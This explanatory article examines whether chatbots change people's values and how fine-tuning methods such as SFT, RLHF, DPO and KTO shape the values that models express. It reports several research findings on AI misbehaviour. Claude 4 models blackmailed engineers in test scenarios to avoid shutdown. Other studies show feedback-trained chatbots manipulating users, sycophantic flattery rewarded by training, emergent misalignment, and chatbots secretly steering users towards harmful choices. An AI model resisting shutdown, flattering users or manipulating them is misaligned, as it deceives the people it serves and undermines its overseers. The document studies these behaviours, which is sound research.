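# Fine-tuning and AI-driven change in human values

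## What it means to say an AI changes a person's values

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on new data or rewards. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. AI companies use it to turn raw text predictors into chatbots. People now ask those chatbots about jobs, marriages and politics, and some researchers have begun to ask whether the chatbots change what people care about. This is easy to misjudge because most of what a conversation changes in a person is not a value.

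*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), an experiment on chatbots and values, describes a woman whom a company offers a better-paid job in another city, while her partner wants to stay. She asks a chatbot what to consider. It gives considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to her, but it happens to say more about her career. Suppose she ends the conversation caring more about getting ahead than when she started it. At least six different things could have happened, and only one of them fits the natural description, that the chatbot changed her values.

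### What a conversation can change

A new belief about the facts can reverse a person's decision without changing what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that makes this precise. A person assigns a worth, *u*, to every complete way the world might turn out. The desirability of an option *X*, written *U*(*X*), is the average of *u* over the outcomes in which *X* holds, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. When she comes to accept a proposition *A*, *u* stays the same, but the desirability of *X* becomes *U*(*A* ∩ *X*), the average over only the outcomes in which both *A* and *X* hold.

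Suppose that in the job offer example, moving is worth 10 to her if her partner finds work in the new city and 2 if he does not, while staying is worth 7. She thinks the chances of his finding work are even, so moving averages 6 and she stays. If she then learns that a firm there will hire him, moving is worth 10 and she goes, with her values unchanged. If she instead learns nothing about his prospects, but the conversation leaves her feeling that a senior post would be worth a good deal even with an unhappy partner at home, the value of moving when he finds no work rises from 2 to 5. Moving then averages 7.5, so she also goes. An observer who saw only her choice could not tell which had happened.

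Some economists have doubted that changes in behaviour need to be explained by changes in values. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is sceptical, because models that attribute preference change to changed beliefs work only under fairly strong constraints, and it would be strange to say that a child who outgrows her favourite games has changed only her beliefs about them. The economists' argument is still a reason for caution, because a chatbot that informs people well will change many of their choices, and those changes are not evidence that their values have changed.

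In both versions of the story, her preference changed, and she now prefers moving to staying. A preference ranks particular options, but an attitude need not compare anything. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as someone's general evaluation of a target entity, which can be a painting, a political candidate or this job. She might come to like the job and still prefer to stay, if she likes her present life more. Attitudes can also last. Some psychologists hold that people construct them on the spot, but Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people can store them in memory. An evaluation of one thing is still an attitude if it lasts ten years.

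Writers on AI often use "preference" to cover both tastes and values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about liking or disliking. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) arranges preferences in layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. This broad usage is reasonable in one respect, since a system that keeps reshaping someone's habits might eventually change her values. But it also makes it easy to overstate what a system has changed. In the first example in *Constructive Alignment*, YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, which is a change in taste rather than values.

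The woman may also have made a moral judgement, such as that her partner is being unfair in asking her to stay. Abele-Brehm (2023), in *Moral judgment*, notes that such judgements rest on values, so people with different values may regard different behaviour as moral. It is riskier to infer a change in values from a change in judgement. Her view of her partner could have shifted because her values did, or because the conversation reminded her that he had once promised to move.

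### Values as a ranking

The most widely used account of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who summarises it in *Understanding values* (2022). He describes values as emotionally charged beliefs about desirable goals. They apply beyond specific actions and situations, which distinguishes them from attitudes and norms. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and one another, mostly without noticing. They tend to become aware of a value when a decision involves a conflict between it and another value they cherish. Each person ranks their values by importance.

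Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Power and achievement, which he groups as self-enhancement, are opposite universalism and benevolence, which he groups as self-transcendence. Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) are opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Hedonism is between openness to change and self-enhancement. A later version of the theory has nineteen narrower values on the same circle. Rahman and colleagues use that version and also divide the circle into two halves, values that regulate a person's own interests and values that regulate relations with others. In the job offer, values from one half conflict with values from the other.

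Because the theory is about the order of a person's values, the absolute level of concern matters less. Someone who rates every value 5 on a questionnaire and someone who rates every value 3 have the same priorities. The woman with the job offer could therefore change her priorities while loving her partner as much as before, if advancement became more important relative to her other goals. The change would also have to show up outside this decision, for instance in what she thinks of a colleague who turned down a promotion or in how she spends her weekends.

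Orderings of this kind usually shift over years. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and compared each person's rankings at the start and end. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.61. Millennials, the youngest group, averaged 0.48 and baby boomers 0.64. These figures probably understate how stable people's values are, because much of the shortfall from 1 looks like noise in the questionnaire. When the researchers took the values one at a time and checked whether people kept their positions relative to each other, the average correlation was 0.53 after one year and still 0.44 after twelve. If real change were the main cause of the shortfall, the correlation should have kept falling steeply after the first year.

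Still, adults' values do change. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two German panels covering 18 and 26 years and found that all values kept changing until about age 40, though more slowly than earlier in life. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less so. Adolescents tend to move the other way, towards self-enhancement and openness, according to the review of earlier work in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*. So to show that a chatbot changed a person's values, one has to compare them with how they would have developed without it. A woman in her thirties would probably have come to care slightly less about advancement anyway, while a sixteen-year-old would be expected to become somewhat more ambitious.

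Momentary value priorities can change much faster. Rahman and colleagues use "value priorities" to mean the values active during a particular judgement, which respond to context in a way the underlying hierarchy mostly does not. In their experiment, 200 American adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Those who first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini then gave more weight to personal interests, especially self-enhancement, than those who read a fixed AI-written text. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

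The best guess available is that the priorities of the woman in the example moved for the afternoon. This is uncertain because the participants were advising strangers, and Rahman and colleagues allow that a dilemma of one's own could have a larger or longer-lasting effect. Whether such a short-lived shift counts as a change of values depends partly on how the term is defined. One commenter under Schwartz's summary, drawing on studies in Finland, finds it problematic to call it one, because value surveys there returned to baseline after the pandemic. The blog comment includes no data, but it draws a good distinction, since a person whose priorities shift and then return has not given up one set of values for another.

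### Two claims that share a word

People make two different claims about fine-tuning and human values. The first is that developers fine-tune a model, and the model then influences people. For example, a company might train its chatbot on users' ratings. If users give higher ratings to answers that take their ambitions seriously, the chatbot might learn to raise career considerations first whenever work and family conflict. The training changes the model's parameters. It affects a user only through what the chatbot writes to her, which she may well dismiss. Supporting this claim requires studying what the training rewarded, how it changed the model's answers, and how those answers affected people.

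The other claim applies the word "fine-tuning" to the person. A forum post, *Human Fine-Tuning* (2026), uses the term for any change that experience makes in someone, comparing the brain to a pre-trained network that then meets new data. AI plays a part when it arranges the experience. If the woman consults a chatbot every day for two years, and it puts career considerations first every time, she may learn to consider them first herself. This could happen without any developer intending it or causing it by fine-tuning, because the chatbot could have picked up the habit from its original training text. Testing this claim requires evidence about people under long exposure, so a ten-minute experiment provides little evidence for or against it.

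Some writers join the two claims into a loop. The blog post *What Happens When You SFT a Human on an LLM* (2026) takes its title from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. It argues that AI differs from the printing press because the press did not update, whereas each new model learns from text by people whom earlier models have already been "subtly" fine-tuning. The post illustrates how people use the term "fine-tuning" but offers no measurements. The loop also requires AI's influence to last long enough to affect what people write, which may be more likely for wording than for values. Rahman and colleagues found that participants reused vocabulary and ideas from their own chats in advice they wrote immediately afterwards, but found no statistical link between how much a person reused and how far that person's priorities moved.

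### The order of questions

Both claims can be judged by asking the same things in the same order.

1. Does training give the model a tendency to influence people in some direction? (For human fine-tuning: does the experience that the AI arranges push in some direction, whatever the reason?)
2. Do people actually move?
3. Does the movement last, and does it generalise to decisions other than the one they were discussing?
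4. Is it wrongful?

Answering yes to one of these questions leaves the next one open. A company could train a model to persuade and find that its users' views do not change. People's views can also change when nobody has shown that training is responsible. Rahman and colleagues instructed their chatbots to act as thinking partners, named no values and forbade recommendations, yet participants' views still changed. The cause might be fine-tuning, the text the models first learned from, or the extra time that participants in the chat groups spent on the dilemma, which the design could not separate from the conversation itself.

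When people do change, the effect may fade, as it did there, or it may last but stay narrow. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which a chatbot was prompted to shift people's moral judgements, and five-minute chats with it shifted them for two weeks. But people can change their judgement on a moral question without changing how they rank their values, and the experiment doesn't show whether these people would weigh anything differently in another part of their lives.

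A change in values that lasts and generalises may still be unobjectionable. Schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes, and Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions regard such shaping as part of their job. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. Where to draw these lines is an ethical question that can't be settled by measuring how far people's values moved.

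An AI's influence can still matter when the answer to the third question is no. According to research that Rahman and colleagues draw on, the values active at the moment of judgement best predict the choice, and people who ask a chatbot for help with a decision are often at that moment. The woman might care more about advancement for a single afternoon, sign the contract that afternoon, and live in the other city for ten years. Her values would be the same as before, so any complaint she had would be about how she came to decide.

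## How fine-tuning changes what a model does

If a chatbot keeps mentioning the woman's career before her partner, the habit comes from its parameters, which its developers set in several rounds of training. The rounds need different data and reward different things, and some are much more likely than others to change the values the model expresses.

### Pre-training and example answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's parameters therefore determine how probable each reply to a prompt is, and training changes those probabilities.

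Pre-training comes first and uses enormous amounts of text. At each point in a document, the training program checks how probable the model made the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text. The resulting model predicts text well but is poor at giving advice. Given the woman's question, it might answer, or it might continue with more questions like those people post on advice forums. It will also have learned many opinions about careers and marriages.

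Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next step. It repeats the same procedure on prompts paired with example replies written by people or another model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective as minimising the average of −log π(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the example reply and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that reply. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total and a token at 0.9 adds only 0.11, so the tokens to which the model gave low probability have the most effect on training.

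Developers can fine-tune every parameter or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Neither method stores a rule such as "mention the partner first" in the model. The adjusted parameters also help produce replies to other prompts, so training on one kind of question can change the answers to another.

### Comparisons, rewards and the pull of the starting model

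People can often tell which of two answers they prefer even when they could not have written either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. Its data consists of prompts, each with two replies and a record of which one a rater chose.

Developers first train a separate reward model on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a numerical score, *r*. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater choosing one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring reply has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, without changing the chatbot's parameters. The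 scores therefore reflect whatever criteria the raters used. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, which may differ from what is good for a user in the long run.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. The most familiar algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This stage needs prompts but no example replies, so the chatbot can learn to write things that nobody demonstrated. The usual objective is to maximise

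expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's current probability to its probability before this stage, averaged over the replies the chatbot now writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a chatbot that strays far from where it started may produce replies that score well but read badly. Developers choose the number β, which sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

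This objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another must bring no gain, which requires the logarithm of each reply's new probability over its old one to equal its reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for all replies. Therefore

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β),

where the symbol ∝ means "in proportion to" and the results are scaled to add up to 1. Bhatia and colleagues give the same relation with the reward on the left-hand side.

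Suppose the chatbot has two possible replies to the woman with the job offer. The frank one, which warns that the move could cost her the relationship, has a starting probability of 0.9 and a reward of 1. The flattering one, which tells her that she has earned this and should go, has a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 2. With β at 0.5, the frank reply gets a weight of 0.9 × e², or 6.65, and the flattering reply gets 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46. The flattering reply's probability therefore rises from 10% to about 45%. With the same raters and the same tastes but β at 0.25, the weights are 49.1 and 298.1, and the probability rises to about 86%.

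Flattery always earns a higher reward, but at β = 0.5 the chatbot gets its best net score, about 1.25, by flattering 45% of the time. Flattering every time would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.15, for a net score of 0.85, which is lower than the untrained chatbot's 1.1.

According to the formula, training changes the relative odds of two replies only if their rewards differ, and a reply that starts out very improbable needs a large advantage in reward to become common. Both points help to explain the experiments below. Actual training runs do not reach the exact solution, because a chatbot can write far more replies than any run can sample, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to the final result.

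Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of replies but rearranges the formula so that a reply's reward is the change in its log probability, multiplied by β. It then adjusts the chatbot directly to increase the reward of chosen replies relative to rejected ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still uses reinforcement learning, but has the chatbot write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards.

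### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A company with millions of users usually has isolated ratings, such as a thumbs-up on one reply and a thumbs-down on another, rather than choices between two replies to the same prompt. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that providers get these ratings for free but that standard RLHF cannot use them directly. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), can use them directly.

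*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formulas for KTO. For each rated reply, KTO takes the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its starting probability, then subtracts a baseline, the chatbot's overall divergence from the starting model. It multiplies the result by β and passes it through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Training raises this value for replies with a thumbs-up and lowers it for replies with a thumbs-down. KTO needs neither paired replies nor a reward model to update the chatbot's parameters.

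The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO has separate weights for good and bad ratings, so a developer can make a thumbs-down count for more. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, sets both weights to 1 by default, which gives a thumbs-down no extra weight. The S-shaped curve has a larger effect. It flattens at both ends, so a reply that people liked barely affects the training if the chatbot has become much less likely to give it. According to *KTO*, this helps when the example is mislabelled and hurts when it is what the model needed to learn.

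Williams and colleagues trained chatbots over repeated rounds of KTO, each time using simulated users' ratings of the latest version. Some of the resulting models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible to it. A company that regularly retrains a chatbot on its users' ratings would be following much the same process.

### What researchers measure when they measure a model's values

In the studies that follow, a model's "values" are patterns in its text. Bhatia and colleagues infer them from the stance a model takes on contested questions. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines them as behavioural traits that a model can express in writing, such as curiosity or honesty. The paper does not use Schwartz's framework, partly because that framework presumes an agent with coherent preferences about the world. These definitions are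 reasonable for studying models, but they describe something different from a person's ranked, lasting values.

These experiments also had no users whose values could change, so they can show that training gave a model a leaning but not that the leaning influenced anyone.

### Where a model's expressed values come from

Bhatia and colleagues studied at which stage of training models pick up their stances. They took four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies at intervals during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

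SFT shifted the stances quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 0.38, almost all of it in the first 9% of training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, since 72% of WildChat's examples on the 11 topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer who chose between them for that purpose would also have chosen a political tone, probably without noticing.

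The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and a related method, SimPO, with two popular preference datasets, and concluded that this second stage changes little. Most shifts were small, but the supportive share on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had moved support on immigration. They convincingly attribute the small shifts to the datasets, in which the chosen and rejected replies differ mainly in style and length and seldom in stance. If both replies take the same side, the comparison doesn't push the model towards either side.

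To test this explanation, they built pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, with one reply supporting a position and the other opposing it. When DPO rewarded the supportive replies, support for immigration in the small Llama model rose by 0.53. When it rewarded the opposing replies, which SFT had left with a low probability, the model shifted only partway towards opposition. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO barely moved the model in either direction, probably because of its penalty for divergence, since lowering β, the weight of that penalty, allowed larger shifts. Training on human feedback can therefore change a model's values when raters' choices consistently favour one side and the algorithm allows the model to shift.

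Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the balance of opinion in the training data. They took survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differed, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans. They then made 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models on these sets with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

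Every training sequence exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it sided with either party. The exaggeration appeared on reworded versions of the training questions. On questions outside the training data, the models leaned the same way, but less. The exaggeration was weakest in the sequences that ended with GRPO, and it shrank when the models reasoned before answering. A chatbot trained on opinions that lean slightly one way could therefore come to lean quite heavily. However, the experiments used multiple-choice surveys and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial chatbot's advice.

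An acquired leaning can be hard to undo. In one of the Llama models, a second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture restored neutrality from any starting point. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the model's leaning little, and it took a clear majority of opposing examples to undo a strong one.

Leanings can also spread between models. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models took on part of the leaning, although the training data contained no questions of opinion. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that models became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Checking the training data for opinions would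 not have caught either problem.

### Training one trait and getting others

Developers often want a model to express a particular trait, such as empathy. Arora and colleagues tested what else changes when a model is trained to express one. From four existing preference datasets, they picked out pairs in which only one reply expressed a given trait, and always marked that reply as preferred. They did this for 15 traits and used DPO to train eight models on each trait. They then collected the models' answers to 6,360 prompts on political issues and used another model to label the traits in those answers.

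Training for one trait also brought out related ones, such as innovation with creativity and fairness with justice. Lower values of β made the trained trait more common, which fits the formula above. Honesty, for example, appeared in 16% of answers at β = 0.9 and in 59% at β = 0.01. Bhatia and colleagues report the opposite effect for DPO, with a smaller β keeping the model closer to its starting point. Their result is hard to reconcile with the formula, and the difference may come from how long and how fast each group trained its models.

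Whichever trait they were trained to express, the models also became more validating and more openly empathetic towards the user. This result matters most for the woman with the job offer, since a developer who aimed only at honesty or privacy could end up with a chatbot that affirms her more. But the comparison used models that had been both trained and instructed to express the trait, and in chatbots that had already had post-training, the instruction accounted for most of the increase in the trait. With Mistral's chat model, the target trait appeared in about 3% of answers at first, 4.5% after training alone, 43% with the instruction alone and 49% with both. So the extra validation may come more from the instruction than from fine-tuning. Some of the labels are also unreliable, as human annotators confirmed empathy in only 38% of the training examples that the labelling model had marked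 for it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers reported a more dramatic side effect in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also told users that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

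The effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or in those trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Since the insecure code was identical, the researchers suspect that the model picked up on the apparent intent behind the answers. On this reading, fine-tuning on examples of someone quietly harming a user makes the model more like a character who would do that, in conversations about anything. Other researchers favour different explanations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on what was already in the model.

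Most studies of the effect use a few dozen questions at most, and another model to judge the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, with 3,202 items, that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, which showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed sharply in which behaviours had become more common. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences could be chance.

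The types of misaligned behavior a model shows matter more for its influence on users than its total misalignment score. A user will probably end the conversation if a chatbot calls for the enslavement of humanity, but may not notice if it has become slightly more sycophantic. A single misalignment score might not reveal that change either.

### Training on written principles

AI companies also write down how they want a model to behave and train the model on that text. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then used this kind of training.

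The researchers first tried SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a similar temptation. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they generated new transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They did as well with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The largest set of temptation transcripts had about 85 million tokens. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since the rate was 19% when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution.

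In another experiment, Anthropic trained the underlying model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the material was about blackmail. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The tests cover a small number of scenarios, and Anthropic ran them on its own models, but the drops are large.

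Documents of this kind can also determine which value a model draws from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on such documents before fine-tuning. Their forum post of the same title gives a deliberately silly example. One model's documents attributed its taste in cheese to a belief in affordable goods, and another's attributed it to favouring America. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards the first leaned towards affordability in general and the second towards America. A preference dataset alone therefore does not determine which values a model will express.

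Researchers disagree about how well such training lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about good or bad AI behaviour tended to disappear after a model was trained in reasoning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that models adopted a constitution's preferences but still learned to break its rules when later training rewarded them for doing so. They also found that changing the reasons the constitution gave for its rules made little difference.

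These findings conflict less than they seem to. The reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' test rewarded harmless behaviour, as the constitution did, while Khursheed and colleagues chose rewards that conflicted with it. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods do not replace good rewards. If a constitution tells a chatbot to leave the woman's decision to her, and later training rewards the replies she enjoys most, the chatbot may stop following that instruction.

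## How far experience can train a person as data trains a model

*Human Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 forum post from Gabriel Alfour's blog, applies the term "fine-tuning" to people. Alfour co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, according to the introduction to his 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Is AI going to ruin everything?* In the interview, he says the most likely answer is "yes". He had fine-tuned many language models before writing the post, and he borrowed the term because he could find no ordinary word for the way experience changes someone. He found "learning" too specific and "transformation" too general.

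Alfour's examples range from memorising foreign vocabulary to bereavement. A term this broad makes the basic claim true by definition, since nobody doubts that experience changes people. A stronger claim needs testing, that someone who controls enough of a person's experience could move her values in a chosen direction, as a developer can with a model's. Alfour nearly makes this claim when he writes that people will come to care about anything that holds their attention.

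### Alfour's four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is association. If one thing follows another often enough, people come to expect the second whenever they meet the first, whether or not the two are connected. Alfour's examples include a pupil who learns to answer "scattering" when a teacher asks why the sky is blue, and feels she has understood something. He thinks political memes exploit the same tendency by showing opponents as ugly and crying.

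Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since Ivan Pavlov's dogs began to salivate at signals that regularly came before food. Later experiments found that people like a neutral picture more after seeing it alongside pleasant pictures, and less after seeing it alongside unpleasant ones. This effect, called evaluative conditioning, is usually modest, and it is larger in people who can recall the pairings, which counts against Alfour's suggestion that people absorb such associations without noticing. The conditioning also changes only their attitude towards the thing in the picture, and Alfour has no evidence that anything more general changes with it.

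Alfour uses "aesthetics" to mean the opinions people form about whatever they keep paying attention to. Growing up in France, he saw American diners in the background of films without ever learning the word for them. Years later a friend took him to a French imitation, and its shiny, uncracked red vinyl struck him as wrong. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, and found that they tended to prefer those they had seen more often. Many later experiments confirmed this mere-exposure effect, although liking can level off or fall after many repetitions.

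Alfour more boldly predicts that someone who reads only right-wing opinions will find some better than others, adopt a position close to those, and regard it as her own fair judgement. If she had read only left-wing opinions, she would have ended up on the left. This is plausible, because people tend to judge things by comparison with what else they have seen. But adopting a political outlook is a much bigger change than coming to like a familiar face, and the post cites no study in which anyone's politics changed in this way.

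People also have an imagined audience of those whose approval they want. A child about to do something silly pictures a parent scolding her and looks round first. Alfour thinks that a single film, conversation or humiliation can change who is in this audience, and with it what a person finds shameful or admirable. That would be much closer to a change in values than a fondness for diners. Some laboratory evidence suggests that imagined observers matter. In 1990 Mark Baldwin and colleagues showed psychology graduate students photographs too briefly for them to recognise. The students rated their own research ideas lower after seeing their department chair scowl than after seeing someone else look approving. However, many other experiments with subliminal images have failed to replicate, and this one tested an audience that the students already had. The post offers only anecdotes to support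 the idea that a film can replace the audience.

Alfour's remaining mechanism is the "ontological nudge", a new concept that changes what a person notices without changing any of her beliefs. When he learned as a child what a nest was, he began looking for nests in trees. He argues that adults do the same with concepts such as "incentives" and "micro-aggressions". Someone who sees incentives everywhere may dismiss one political problem after another as hopeless, even though she would have rejected a direct argument that politics is hopeless. Similarly, a chatbot could introduce the idea of self-sabotage to the woman with the job offer, who might then see it in every reason for staying.

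Research on framing is the closest match. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but when they described it as letting 400 die, only 22% did. Alfour distinguishes ontological nudges from framing because a frame usually lasts for one conversation or film, while a concept stays with the person. The experiments therefore do not support his claim that the effect lasts, which is the part that matters most for values. Studies of economics students are more relevant to that part. Some found them less cooperative than other students in games played for money, but researchers disagree about whether studying economics makes people less cooperative or attracts people who already are.

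### Where the comparison with training breaks down

A developer who fine-tunes a model can calculate which direction to change each parameter to make a desired reply more probable, and then change it that way. Nobody can do this to a brain, because experience changes the connections between neurons according to the brain's own rules, and an outsider sees only what the person says and does. Two people can respond to the same experience in opposite ways. If a chatbot keeps bringing up the woman's career, she might start to think about it more, or she might find the advice cold and think more about her partner.

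People also react less predictably than neural networks to the same input, at least in perception. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes experiments with images that researchers altered almost invisibly to mislead neural networks. In one experiment, people gave the answer that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network gave it on 85%, even though the researchers designed the alteration without using that network's parameters.

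Training also needs a defined objective, such as the average loss on example answers or the score from a reward model. A developer can reward a model for mentioning careers first, but nobody can set that objective for the woman. She judges what happens to her by her own pleasures, worries and existing values, and these affect what she takes from a conversation.

These two differences weaken the analogy most, and using an assistant for longer would not remove them. An assistant that remembered years of conversations could learn a lot about what persuades her, but it would still have no direct access to her brain and no way to set what she finds rewarding.

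The difference in repetition between training a person and training a model is smaller than it looks. Someone who consults a chatbot once a day for two years will have about 730 conversations with it. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples. A person would reach that number in two years with about eight conversations a day, which is quite possible for someone who uses an assistant at work. People can also change without any repetition. Alfour describes relatives and friends who became lastingly sadder and less hopeful after a single violent loss, whereas one ordinary training example barely alters a model. The number of exposures is therefore a poor guide to how much a person will change.

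The rest of her experience during those two years probably matters more. During fine-tuning, a model learns only from the data its developers have chosen. A fifteen-minute conversation takes up less than 2% of the woman's waking day, and the rest of the time she hears from her partner, her colleagues and her parents, who may disagree with the chatbot and with one another. Balanced data restored neutrality in one of Bhatia and colleagues' models. Ordinary life isn't a balanced dataset, but it usually contains more than one point of view.

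A lasting, personalised assistant could reduce this protection. It might summarise her news, draft her messages to her partner and suggest whom to see at the weekend, so that much of what reached her from other people would pass through it first. It would then account for much more of her experience than the time she spent talking to it.

She can also notice what is happening and leave, whereas a model cannot skip a training example. How much this protects her depends on how well people notice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants, who considered hypothetical decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. Some discussed the decisions with a helpful chatbot, and others with one secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful option. In emotional scenarios, such as how to handle a conflict,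 participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 13% with the helpful one. Giving the manipulative chatbot a list of established psychological tactics did not change the rate.

In those scenarios, 86% of the people who had talked to the manipulative chatbot found it helpful, almost the same as the 87% for the honest one. Only 8% mentioned any sign of a hidden motive, though the researchers did not ask about motives directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. People were more alert when the decision was about money. Participants may also have become easier to steer as they worked through the emotional scenarios, but the evidence for this was weak and not statistically significant. If familiarity does lower people's guard, long use of an assistant would weaken this protection. The woman would also find it harder to leave the assistant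 once it held years of her plans and correspondence.

The remaining difference is that developers can start again. They can save a copy of a model, try a training method, discard the result and try another. Anyone who tries to influence the woman gets one attempt at each conversation and never finds out how she would have responded to a different one. A company with millions of users can partly make up for this by trying different versions of a chatbot on different people, though that shows what works on average rather than what works on her. It could also practise on simulated people, which researchers have shown can work on a small scale.

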